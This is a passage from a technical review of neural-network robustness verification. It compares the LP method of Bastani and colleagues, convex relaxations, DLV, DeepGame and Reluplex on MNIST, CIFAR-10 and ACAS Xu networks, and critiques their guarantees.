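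The one-input network has four regions. The LP returns 4 for the region around x₀ = 0, 17/12 for the next one to the left, 1.5 for the one after that, and no solution for the last. The smallest value, 17/12, is ρ. Croce and colleagues applied their search to networks with up to 2.8 million neurons and found that standard attacks had greatly overestimated the robustness of some of them, particularly those trained to be robust.

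### How much more the LP found

Bastani and colleagues tested their method on LeNet, a convolutional network that labelled 99.08% of MNIST test images correctly. They set ε to 20 levels out of 255 and compared the LP with the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues. Both methods targeted the label LeNet ranked second, and they took about the same time per image.

The attack found an adversarial example within the threshold for 132 of the 10,000 test images (1.32%), and the LP found one for 715 (7.15%). The fast gradient sign method, with a step of 20 levels, found one for a single test image and for four of the 60,000 training images. Someone who tested this network with the gradient sign method alone could have reported a frequency of 0.01%.

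One reviewer asked Bastani and colleagues to support their claim that finding more adversarial examples is enough to show that the LP is less biased. The claim holds here because each method gives an upper bound on ρ, so the method that finds examples within ε for more images gives a more accurate frequency. The LP's bound may still be looser on some images, so taking the smaller of the two distances for each image would have been better still.

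It is less certain that the comparison was fair to the attack. Another reviewer complained that there was no evidence the attack had been reproduced correctly. Bastani and colleagues describe it as minimising the L∞ size of the change, but Szegedy and colleagues minimised the Euclidean length. If the software also minimised Euclidean length, then the attack was not minimising the norm it was scored on, and part of the fivefold gap would come from that mismatch.

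Severity is hard to compare across methods because the averages can cover different sets of images. The attack's average severity was 11.9 levels over the 132 images where it succeeded, while the LP's was 12.4 levels over 715 images. The attack's lower average is therefore not evidence that it found closer examples.

The true frequency for LeNet is at least 7.15%, and there is some reason to think it is much higher. Tjeng and colleagues studied a convolutional MNIST network that had undergone adversarial training, and proved that between 4.21% and 7.21% of test images fail when each pixel may change by 0.1, or about 25 levels. LeNet had no such training, yet a true frequency near 7% at 20 levels would make it almost as robust as the adversarially trained network. This comparison is only weak evidence because the two networks have different designs.

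Even strong modern attacks miss some cases. Tjeng and colleagues calculated that a different adversarially trained network failed in exactly 9.74% of cases, while an iterative gradient attack had found failures in 9.03%. For a network trained to withstand much larger changes, of up to 0.4, the exact figure was 48.98%, and the attack found 39.22%.

### The overfitting experiment

Bastani and colleagues then tested their suspicion about defences. They generated adversarial examples for the training images, added them to the training set and continued training at a reduced rate, a procedure called fine-tuning. They did this once with examples from the optimisation attack and once with examples from the LP, for one or two rounds each, and measured every resulting network with both methods. All frequencies and severities are for ε = 20:

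| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency by attack | Frequency by LP | Severity by attack | Severity by LP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Tuned on attack, one round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Tuned on attack, two rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Tuned on LP, one round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
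| Tuned on LP, two rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

After two rounds of training on the attack's examples, the number of images on which the attack succeeded fell by a quarter, from 132 to 99. A researcher following the usual procedure would have reported that the network had become more robust. But the number of images that failed by the LP's measure barely changed, falling from 715 to 697. Two rounds of training on the LP's examples instead reduced that number to 503.

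One reviewer objected that Bastani and colleagues were doing what they had accused others of, because they too trained on examples from their own algorithm and then used the same algorithm to measure ρ. The table partly supports this objection, since each method ranks the network tuned on its own examples first. By the attack's measure, the network tuned on the attack has a frequency of 0.99% and the one tuned on the LP has 1.12%.

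Tuning on the LP, however, also cut the frequency found with the attack by 15%, while tuning on the attack cut the frequency found with the LP by less than 3%. This suggests that tuning on the LP's examples generalized better. To confirm it, Bastani and colleagues would have needed a measure that neither network had been tuned on. The gradient sign method had found only one example to begin with, so it was unsuitable, and exact solvers couldn't yet handle a network of this size.

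The two sets of training examples also differed in how far the wrong label had to win. An LP solution lies exactly on the border where two labels tie, like x = 4 in the one-input network, and rounding it to MNIST's whole-number pixels often pushes it back across the border. Bastani and colleagues therefore required the wrong label to win by a margin in the examples they used for fine-tuning. They set the margin at 3.0 for the LP but only 0.15 for the attack, because the attack found far fewer examples with a larger one. Some of the LP-tuned network's advantage may come from this wider margin instead of from the search method. They also did only one training run of each kind, and a difference as small as 18 images in 10,000 could easily be chance.

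For the network tuned on the LP, the drop in the LP's severity from 12.4 to 11.7 probably reflects the flaw in that statistic rather than a loss of robustness. If the 503 images that still failed kept roughly their old distances, the 212 that no longer failed had an average distance of about 14 levels, so removing them lowered the overall average.

The experiment does show that a robustness score depends on the attack used to compute it. The same fine-tuned network was 25% better than the original by one method and 2.5% better by the other. Both figures come from comparing understated frequencies, and neither method proved any image safe.

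### A larger network

For CIFAR-10, Bastani and colleagues used Network in Network, a 23-layer classifier with 91.31% test accuracy. The LP found adversarial examples within 20 levels for 61.5% of images, at an average distance of 2.82 levels. One round of fine-tuning lowered that share to 59.6% and raised the average distance to 3.88 levels. Test accuracy fell to 90.35%, which means about 11% more mistakes on ordinary images. Bastani and colleagues concluded that a large improvement would require new techniques.

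They did not report the optimisation attack's results on this network, and one reviewer criticised the omission. The evidence for overfitting therefore comes only from LeNet on MNIST.

Each CIFAR-10 image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. The training set has 50,000 images, so generating the examples alone for one round of fine-tuning would take six to nine days on such a machine. The same reviewer doubted that the method could extend to ImageNet, which has over a million images.

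### Relaxing the constraints outward

Bastani and colleagues made the set of candidates convex by removing real ones, so their linear program could miss an adversarial example. Later researchers found that linear programs could be used to prove that none exists if the set was made convex by adding impossible candidates, which is called a convex relaxation. If the enlarged set contains no input with a wrong label, neither does the real set.

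For a ReLU whose input z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the usual relaxation replaces the two cases with three linear constraints on the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These describe a triangle. Two of its sides form the bent line of the ReLU, and the third joins the ends of that line. The impossible pair from earlier, an input of 0 with an output of 0.5, lies on the third side when z ranges from −1 to 1.

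Take the one-input network with x₀ = 0 and δ = 1.25. Only ReLU(−x − 1) can change state in this interval. Its input lies between −2.25 and 0.25, so the third constraint says that its output is at most 0.1(1.25 − x). This gives

g(x) ≥ 1 − 0.25x − 0.325(1.25 − x) = 0.59375 + 0.075x,

which is at least 0.5 throughout the interval. The label is therefore A everywhere in it, which interval arithmetic on the whole interval couldn't prove. The same calculation at δ = 1.4 gives a lower bound of 0.05 and still succeeds. So the relaxation proves that ρ is at least 1.4, where the restriction showed only that it is at most 4.

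With many ReLUs, the impossible candidates accumulate from layer to layer and the bound gets looser. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower bound from several such methods was less than half the true minimum distance in the L∞ norm. The methods differ mainly in how much computation they need. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) bounds the scores directly from l and u and finds the largest provable radius by binary search. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) computes its lower bounds by solving linear programs, which took so much more computation that the experiment covered only ten samples. It uses an attack for the upper bounds.

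Tjeng and colleagues avoided the looseness by giving each uncertain ReLU an extra variable that must equal 0 if the ReLU is inactive and 1 if it is active. This makes the problem exact, whereas allowing fractions would turn it back into the triangle relaxation. The solver has to try both values only where it can't rule one out. In an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs that had been trained with such proofs in mind, an average of about 121 ReLUs per image remained uncertain at ε = 0.1. In about ten hours, the solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the 10,000 test images and proved the network robust on the rest.

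## DLV: exhaustive search of a discretised neighbourhood, layer by layer

Bastani and colleagues considered every point in one linear region and ignored the rest of the neighbourhood. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) instead spread a finite set of points over the whole neighbourhood, ran the network on each and looked for a change of label. Their tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), ran on image classifiers with up to 138 million weights and biases, at a time when exact solvers could manage a few hundred neurons. But a finite set of points leaves gaps, and a "safe" verdict from DLV means little if the network could give a different label to a point in one of them.

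### Manipulations and ladders

An image's activation at a layer is the list of values that the layer's units output for it. At the input layer, this is the image itself. Huang and colleagues start with an image x and a region around its activation at some layer, and assume that a person would give everything in the region the same label as x. The network is safe at x if every activation in the region leads to N(x), the label the network gives x. When the layer is the input layer and the region is a norm ball, this is local robustness.

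The region contains infinitely many activations, so the search goes through it in steps. Each permitted step, called a manipulation, changes some of the layer's values by a fixed amount. The step spans a box containing every activation between its start and end. The box is an interval for one input and a rectangle for two.

A ladder is a series of steps that starts at the activation of x and continues until the next step would leave the region. Huang and colleagues require the ladders to include every permitted step from every point they reach, and the boxes between consecutive points to cover the whole region. If the label never changes along any ladder, they call the network safe with respect to the manipulations. In these terms, the fast gradient sign method follows only one ladder, and its boxes don't cover the region.

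For the one-input network at x₀ = 0, suppose the region runs from −3 to 3 and each step is 1 in either direction. One ladder is 0, 1, 2, 3 and another is 0, −1, −2, −3. From left to right, the scores at the seven points are 1.5, 1.25, 1.25, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All are positive, so the label is A at every point and the network is safe with respect to unit steps. With steps of 0.5, the third step to the left reaches −1.5, where the score is −0.25 and the label is B.

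Smaller steps aren't always better. Steps of 1/3 miss the pocket that steps of 1/2 found, because they land on either side of it, at −4/3 and −5/3. Only steps no longer than the pocket's width of 1/6 are certain to land in it, wherever it is.

### When checking the rungs is enough

Huang and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that a network that is safe over the whole region is also safe with respect to any set of manipulations, because the rungs are part of the region. Their Theorem 2 is the converse, which is more useful but holds only if the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if its box contains no activation whose label differs from the labels at both ends.

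To see why Theorem 2 holds, suppose that every rung has the label N(x) and every step is minimal. Any activation inside a box must share its label with one of the two ends, so it also has the label N(x). Since the boxes cover the region, the label is N(x) everywhere in it.

On the small network, the step from −1 to −2 isn't minimal, because both ends have label A but −1.5 has label B. The half steps are minimal. Between −1 and −1.5, for example, the label changes only once, from A to B, so every point in between has the same label as one of the ends, and the search detects the change by comparing the ends. By Theorem 2, a search in half steps determines whether the network is safe between −3 and 3.

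We know that the half steps are minimal only because we have worked out where the label changes. For an unfamiliar network, we would have to prove that no other label occurs between the ends of each step, which is the original verification problem on a smaller box. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is not practical.

Huang et al. justify checking separate points by observing that digital images are discrete. If a step changes one pixel by one level out of 255, no other storable image lies between its ends, so the search cannot skip one. Trying every such image would therefore prove robustness for everything an image file can hold. They call this search "exhaustive, albeit impractical", since a box of radius 20 around one MNIST digit contains 41⁷⁸⁴ images.

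### From one layer to the next

Huang and colleagues tried to make the steps finer by continuing the search inside the network. They argued that a deep network gradually transforms images into a form in which the classes are easy to separate, so the deeper layers are a good place to look for label changes. At each layer, DLV goes through the same procedure:

1. It chooses a region. After the first layer searched, the new region must be large enough to contain whatever the previous region leads to.
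2. It chooses steps that refine those of the previous layer, meaning that a series of new steps reproduces each old one.
3. It searches the ladders. If the label changes, the search ends with a possible adversarial example. Otherwise, DLV moves on to the next layer, until it reaches the output.

By Theorem 3 of the DLV paper, if the steps at a layer refine those at the previous layer, then safety with respect to the new steps implies safety with respect to the old ones. Searching the deeper layer can therefore find label changes that the search at the previous layer skipped.

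In the small network, the hidden layer has four values, one for each ReLU. The unit step from −1 to −2 at the input changes them from (9, 0, 0, 0) to (8, 1, 0.5, 0). If all four units use the same step size, it can't be 1, because the third unit has to move by 0.5. With hidden steps of 0.5, the search also tries (8.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Those are the values for x = −1.5, where the label is B, so the search finds the pocket that unit steps at the input missed.

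Exact refinement soon becomes computationally demanding, because the definition covers steps from every point in the region, not just from the rungs. The step from −1.2 to −2.2 changes the four units by −1, 1, 0.7 and 0.2, which requires hidden steps of 0.1, and other starting points require even smaller steps. Huang and colleagues found that exact calculations easily produced steps so small that the search took an unacceptable amount of computation.

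They therefore relaxed the rule with a precision ε. Under the relaxed rule, a series of new steps only has to finish with a step of length at most ε whose box contains the old step's endpoint, rather than reach that endpoint exactly. On the small network with ε = 2, a single hidden step that changes all four units by 1 is enough. But with hidden steps of size 1, the search can reach the hidden values of only the inputs −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it misses the pocket again. Theorem 3 assumes exact refinement, so it doesn't cover the relaxed version.

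### What the solver checks

One of DLV's two uses of Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, is to find regions and step sizes that satisfy the conditions linking one layer to the next. These conditions apply to every activation in a region, so the formulas contain "for every" quantifiers as well as "there exists" quantifiers.

DLV must also map a hidden activation back to an image. Z3 works backwards one layer at a time, searching for values in the previous layer that would produce the given ones. (If the layer uses a sigmoid function, DLV inverts it.) Several images may produce the same hidden activation, but DLV can use any of them, since the network must give them all the same label. DLV then runs the network on the image to get the label.

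Sometimes Z3 finds no solution because no input produces that combination of values. On the small network, the hidden values (8, 0, 0, 0) are impossible because the first unit outputs 8 only at x = −2, where the second unit outputs 1 instead of 0. DLV can safely discard such activations.

Unlike Reluplex, DLV labels each point by running the network normally, and it uses Z3 mainly to choose which points to try. Using a solver doesn't by itself make DLV's result a proof about the inputs between those points.

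### A label change that the input-layer search missed

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the layer-by-layer method on a network that decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. The network has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each and two outputs. They trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy is over 99%.

They took the input (3.59, 1.11) and allowed each coordinate to change by up to 1, giving a square from 2.59 to 4.59 in one direction and 0.11 to 2.11 in the other. With steps of 1, DLV had nine points to check: the centre, the four corners and the middle of each side. All nine had the same label, so DLV reported that the network was safe with respect to these steps, even though the curve where the label changes passes through the square.

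DLV then moved to the first hidden layer. It selected two of the 20 units, 17 and 19, and allowed their values to change by up to 3.6 and 3.52 respectively. When it mapped the new points back to the plane, one had the other label.

This example supports the layer-by-layer design, since the second search found what the first one missed. It also shows that a "safe" result from one layer can be false for the continuous region, even on a network with two inputs. The deeper search was not guaranteed to succeed either, because nobody had shown that its steps were minimal. With so few inputs, a finer grid at the input layer would have been a simple alternative.

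### Results on image classifiers

For images, DLV started at the first or second hidden layer and searched only a selection of its units. It allowed each selected unit to change by 1 in either direction, in steps of 1, with ε = 1. All experiments ran on a laptop.

| Network | Parameters | Units searched | Time to find an adversarial example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 600,810 | up to 150 of 21,632 | up to several minutes |
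| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | up to 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138,357,544 | up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 | not reported |

On MNIST, Huang and colleagues found a label change for most of the examples within 100 changed units, and for some within 30. In other searches, limited to 40 units, the tool worked through all the layers to the output and reported the network as safe.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the verdict depended on how many units the search could alter. DLV searched repeatedly around one image, with the limit rising in steps from 25 units to 145. It reported the network safe at every limit below 145, but at 145 it found a change that made the network label the image "truck". The image and the network were the same in every run, so each earlier verdict meant only that DLV had found no label change by altering the units it was allowed to.

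Huang and colleagues describe tests of VGG16, a well-known 16-layer ImageNet classifier, on two photographs of street signs. Changing 6,346 units in the second layer, 0.2% of the layer's total, changed the first photograph's label to "bird house". For the second photograph, DLV searched 20,000 units, found no label change and reported the network safe, although the search left out more than 99% of the layer's units.

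They also tested a classifier for German traffic signs with 43 classes, searching up to 1,000 units. DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.79. It took seconds to do the same with a speed limit of 80, which the network classified as 30 with a confidence of 0.99. Another altered sign changed from "go right" to "go straight". Papernot and colleagues had imagined an altered stop sign, and DLV produced one for a real sign classifier, though only as a digital file.

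Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues released their code as *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*. It needs Python 2.7 and an old version of the Keras neural-network library, so these experiments are awkward to repeat today.

### Comparison with two attacks

Huang and colleagues compared DLV with the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack on 500 random MNIST test images. DLV searched the first hidden layer along a single path, which means that it altered the units in a fixed order. The distances are averages over the successful cases:

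| Method | Setting | Success rate | L1 distance | L2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DLV | up to 75 units | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| DLV | up to 150 units | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DLV | up to 450 units | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
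| Saliency map | 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Saliency map | 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The paper calls the last column a Euclidean distance, but the numbers fit the root mean square change per pixel that Szegedy and colleagues used. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 would give a Euclidean length of 2.8, not 0.08. Some of the success rates are also impossible for exactly 500 images, since 17.5% of 500 is 87.5.

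The saliency-map attack offers no guarantee, but on average it found the closest adversarial examples and so gave the tightest upper bounds on ρ. It also succeeded at least as often as DLV. At the settings where all three methods nearly always succeeded, DLV ranked second on distance and the gradient sign method third. DLV took one to two minutes per image. The saliency-map attack took about ten, but it covered ten classes in that time, so Huang and colleagues considered the two similar in speed.

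DLV did better than the saliency-map attack in a test on a single image of a 7. Here it worked on pixels and used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many different orders of changes and concentrates on the promising ones. Both methods turned the 7 into a 3, the saliency-map attack with an L2 distance of 0.17 and DLV with 0.14. If each changed pixel went fully from black to white or back, these distances correspond to about 24 and 15 pixels. The result shows that searching many paths can improve on an attack that follows one, though a single image can't show which method is better in general.

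DLV's negative results also depended on the size of the search. It found no adversarial example for 21% of the images with up to 150 units, but for only 2% with up to 450. So for nearly a fifth of the images, the larger search found an adversarial example where the smaller one had found none.

### What the practical tool leaves out

The theorems describe a search of a whole region in minimal steps. Huang and colleagues dropped several of the theorems' conditions to get results on image classifiers.

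DLV changes only the units whose values are furthest from the layer's average, on the assumption that these carry the most explicit information about the image and that changing them is most likely to change the label. On the small network at x₀ = 0, the hidden values are 10, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 2.5, so DLV would choose the first unit if it selected only one. The second unit becomes active below −1, so with the other three units fixed at 0, DLV can reach only inputs of −1 or above. It therefore cannot reach the pocket, however small its steps are.

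DLV also divides the selected units into small groups, which Huang and colleagues call features, and assumes that the groups are independent. With three possible values for each of 150 units, a full grid would have 3¹⁵⁰ points, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. In the MNIST experiments each group had five units, so there were 30 grids of 243 points, or 7,290 points in total. This smaller search leaves out most combinations. For example, if the label changes only when two units in different groups both decrease, DLV won't try that combination if it has already settled on an increase for the first unit when it reaches the second group. Searching many paths helps, but Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to find the best one only with unlimited samples.

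The step size is also a problem. The argument that images are discrete applies to pixels, but the image experiments took steps of 1 in hidden layers. MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. If a weight of 0.5 connects a pixel to a hidden unit, changing the pixel by one level moves the unit's weighted sum by about 0.002. A step of 1 is about 500 times as large and can skip many storable images.

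#### Regions that nobody can see

Kuper raised a different doubt in 2016. The method assumes that a person would give everything in the region the same label. People can judge this for images, but it is much harder to see how they could judge whether two lists of hidden activations are close enough.

If DLV finds a label change in a hidden layer, the corresponding image may look noticeably different from the original. Kuper thought the changes to some of the street signs were obvious, and Huang and colleagues say that people can recognise the changes to their CIFAR-10 images. If a person would keep the original label, the network has still made a mistake, but the change was visible.

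If DLV finds no label change, the verdict doesn't come with a distance in pixels. A region defined by changes of up to 1 in 150 hidden units needn't contain any norm ball around the image. Even a perfect search of that region would therefore give no lower bound on ρ, unless someone also showed that the region covered such a ball. (Kuper's other main reservation was that each search covers the surroundings of only one input.)

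#### Cost

Even with these shortcuts, verification takes time exponential in the number of features and is prohibitively complex for larger images, as Huang and colleagues write in their conclusion. They suggest running it in parallel, but that would help only by a constant factor, while each added group multiplies the number of combinations. DLV can run VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, and search it for adversarial examples, but this doesn't show that DLV can verify a network that large.

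### The dispute over the guarantee

Huang and colleagues say that their method is guaranteed to find an adversarial example for a given region and set of manipulations if the manipulations are minimal, which is a fair statement of Theorem 2. Elsewhere in the paper, they omit this condition and promise that the method finds a misclassification if one exists. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, published in 2018, also omits the condition in its description of the key features.

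Other researchers correctly objected to two of DLV's shortcuts. Katz and colleagues point out that DLV's "safe" answers hold only if the finite sets of points correctly represent the infinite regions around them, whereas Reluplex can guarantee that there are "no irregularities hiding between the discrete points". Goodfellow and Papernot criticise the selection of units. DLV could miss an adversarial example that changes a unit it has assumed to be irrelevant, so it can't give an absolute guarantee.

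In the 2017 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues answered the comparison with Reluplex by noting that it had handled only 300 ReLUs, while their MNIST network had 630,016. They also questioned the benefit of treating continuous regions directly, since Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. The point about size is fair, since Katz and colleagues needed about four hours for one robustness query on a network with five inputs. But the point about linearity doesn't make the gaps between the tested points safe, as the earlier example showed when nine points in the plane missed a label change.

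Surveys and later papers classify DLV in incompatible ways:

- Tjeng and colleagues list it among incomplete verifiers, which they describe as reasoning about an enlarged set of outputs and leaving some robust inputs undecided. DLV isn't a complete verifier in practice, but this description doesn't fit it. DLV checks too few points instead of too many, so its typical mistake is to call an input safe when it isn't.
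- Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, call it sound and complete, citing the assumptions that images are discrete and manipulations minimal. In the same table they credit it with networks of over 138 million parameters. The two entries describe different things, because the version that ran on VGG16 didn't meet the assumptions.
- Liu and colleagues come closest. They say that the original DLV is always complete but sound only if the search tree is minimal. They add that their own reimplementation is sound but not complete, so two programs with the same name have different guarantees.
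- *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, says that soundness is hard to guarantee because it depends partly on how fine the discretisation is. It also warns that the number of cases can explode on larger networks.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the versions are separated. The table uses the stricter definition of completeness from the first section:

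| Version of DLV | Sound? | Complete? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole region, minimal steps, exact refinement | yes | yes, given enough time |
| Every storable image in a pixel box | for storable images | for storable images |
| The tool as run on image classifiers | no | no |
| The reimplementation by Liu and colleagues | yes | no |

The third row matters most to anyone choosing a verifier. An adversarial example from DLV is real, but a "safe" verdict on an image classifier means only that the search found none. The search covers more combinations than a single gradient step, but it proves nothing about the points between those it checked.

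### Choosing the step from the network's steepness

Three of DLV's four inventors later worked on the missing condition with two colleagues. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* describes their method, which combines a grid of points with a Lipschitz constant, as Zakrzewski had done for fuel gauges.

The method puts a grid with spacing τ over the inputs themselves. In the L∞ norm, no input is further than τ/2 from a grid point. At each grid point, let m be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and let K₁ and K₂ be Lipschitz constants for the top label's score and a competing one. The label can't change before the nearest grid point takes over if

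τ ≤ 2m / (K₁ + K₂)

for every competing label. If this holds at every grid point, and the nearest grid point with another label is at distance D, then

D − τ/2 ≤ ρ ≤ D.

On the one-input network, label A's score has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and label B's score is constant, so K₁ + K₂ = 3. At x = 3 the gap is 0.25, which limits τ to 2 × 0.25/3 = 1/6. Both the unit steps that missed the pocket and the half steps that happened to hit it are therefore too large to meet the condition. With τ = 1/6, the gap is at least 0.25 at every grid point between −3 and 3, so the condition holds. The nearest grid point with label B is −1.5, so ρ must be between 1.5 − 1/12 and 1.5. Its true value is the lower limit, 17/12.

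This repairs the gap in Theorem 2, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a loose Lipschitz constant makes the spacing tiny. For the Euclidean norm, the largest distance to the nearest grid point also grows with the square root of the number of inputs, reaching 14τ for an MNIST image.

DeepGame, the tool that implements the method, therefore treats the search as a game. One player chooses a group of pixels and the other changes them, and the tool gradually tightens upper and lower bounds on ρ. A user can stop it at any time and keep the bounds reached so far. Tight Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate, according to the game-based paper, so the method assumes that some constant exists and works with a chosen τ. If that τ is too large for the network, the lower bound loses its guarantee, as DLV's verdict does when its steps aren't minimal.

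The proof doesn't extend to the Hamming distance, which counts how many inputs change. For that case, *When to Trust AI* lists a separate method that Kwiatkowska and others published in 2019.

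## How far verification research turned toward local robustness

DLV and the linear-programming method of Bastani and colleagues both grew out of work on adversarial examples. Papers from the period provide a way to test whether the discovery of these examples turned verification research as a whole toward local robustness, because researchers give their reasons in them and report what they verified. The properties they spent computing time on are better evidence of their priorities than the reasons they give, since they write introductions partly to convince readers that the work matters.

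### Reasons given before and after 2016

Pulina and Tacchella wanted to keep a robot arm inside a safe region, and Scheibler and colleagues wanted to keep a pole upright. Scheibler and colleagues published two years after Szegedy and colleagues but cited no work on adversarial examples, so the discovery of adversarial examples did not immediately change every verification project. In 2016, Bastani and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both started from adversarial examples and tested image classifiers. By September 2017, Katz and colleagues offered "a common definition" of local robustness, citing the two 2016 papers and their own 2017 paper, *Reluplex*.

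Kuper's blog posts record one reader's reaction to the change as it happened. Huang and colleagues had dealt with several of Kuper's complaints about the robot-arm study, including the tiny network and the lack of a classification task. But in *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, Kuper was most excited that the property concerned adversarial inputs, a subject Kuper had recently been reading about with enthusiasm. Kuper wrote this in 2016, before anyone could know which properties would become standard, but it is the view of one person, who claimed no expertise. Kuper was also connected to the next project, Reluplex. Katz and colleagues thank Kuper, then at Intel, for comments on it, and Intel partly funded the work.

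The idea of checking a network's behaviour near a known input is older than the discovery of adversarial examples. Pulina and Tacchella seem to have studied a version of it in their follow-up, under the name "local safety". In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues also mention Kurd's early list of verification goals for safety-critical networks, which included robustness to input disturbances and avoiding hazardous outputs. Adversarial examples therefore gave researchers a strong reason to check a property that some of them already had in mind.

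### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex is a mixed case. In their introduction, Katz and colleagues cite the finding that slight changes to an input can make a network behave incorrectly, and argue that this is likely to make systems unsafe. But they tested Reluplex mainly on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing.

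ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Zakrzewski's networks for fuel gauges also replaced look-up tables.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course, and weak and strong turns to the left and right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that simulations can't rule out a fault between the tested inputs.

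They wrote ten properties and checked each on between one and 45 networks. In the table, a case is one property on one network, and the hours cover only the cases that Reluplex settled:

| Property | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
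| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3 and 4: if the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the advice is consistent in a particular region | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 88.7 |
| 7: with large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
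| 8: with large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 cases in about ten days of computing time. It used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee soundness. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the look-up table. Simulations had already suggested this disagreement, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

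They then tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five arbitrary points and five radii in the L∞ norm. Reluplex proved robustness in 19 of the 25 cases and found a counterexample in the other six. These are the results for three of the points, with times in seconds:

| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | counterexample, 135 | counterexample, 239 | counterexample, 24 | robust, 609 | robust, 57 |
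| 3 | robust, 863 | robust, 436 | robust, 99 | robust, 53 | robust, 1 |
| 5 | robust, 14,560 | robust, 4,344 | robust, 1,331 | robust, 221 | robust, 6 |

The network was also robust at point 2 for every radius. At point 4, the largest safe radius was between 0.025 and 0.05.

The 25 robustness tests took about nine hours in total, less than 4% of Reluplex's combined running time on those tests and the ten properties. Measured by computing time, *Reluplex* is mainly a paper about verifying a controller. Later that year, however, the same five researchers wrote *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, which uses the same aircraft networks but is entirely about robustness, so at least this team's emphasis changed.

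### A specification that nobody has to write

Katz and colleagues were drawn to robustness partly because the same specification suits every network, so nobody has to write one for each system. In the September paper, they add that training covers only a finite set of examples, and that people specify robustness in the hope that the network will also behave well on inputs not used in training or testing.

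Their results for property 2 show how hard it can be to write a specification by hand. Reluplex took 23 hours to show that the property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, which meant the flaw was in the specification. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so if they had just advised a turn, they might advise it again even when the other aircraft was far away.

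To test robustness, the user must still choose which points to test and how large δ should be. Katz and colleagues wrote that choosing δ takes a lot of manual tuning. A point deep inside a region where one piece of advice is correct should have a large safe radius, but even a tiny radius may be acceptable near the border between two regions, where the advice ought to change. They therefore suggested a variant that limits how much each label's score may change within δ of the point, instead of forbidding any change of label. They tried it on one aircraft network at five points with δ = 0.018. The network passed at three points with a limit of 0.01 and at all five with a limit of 0.03.

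Image datasets make it easier to choose both the points and δ. The test set supplies the points, and a researcher can use a single δ for all of them if people can't see changes of that size. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes this as common practice. Network designers would like to know whether a network is robust at every relevant image, but nobody can formally define which images are relevant, so they use the test set as an estimate.

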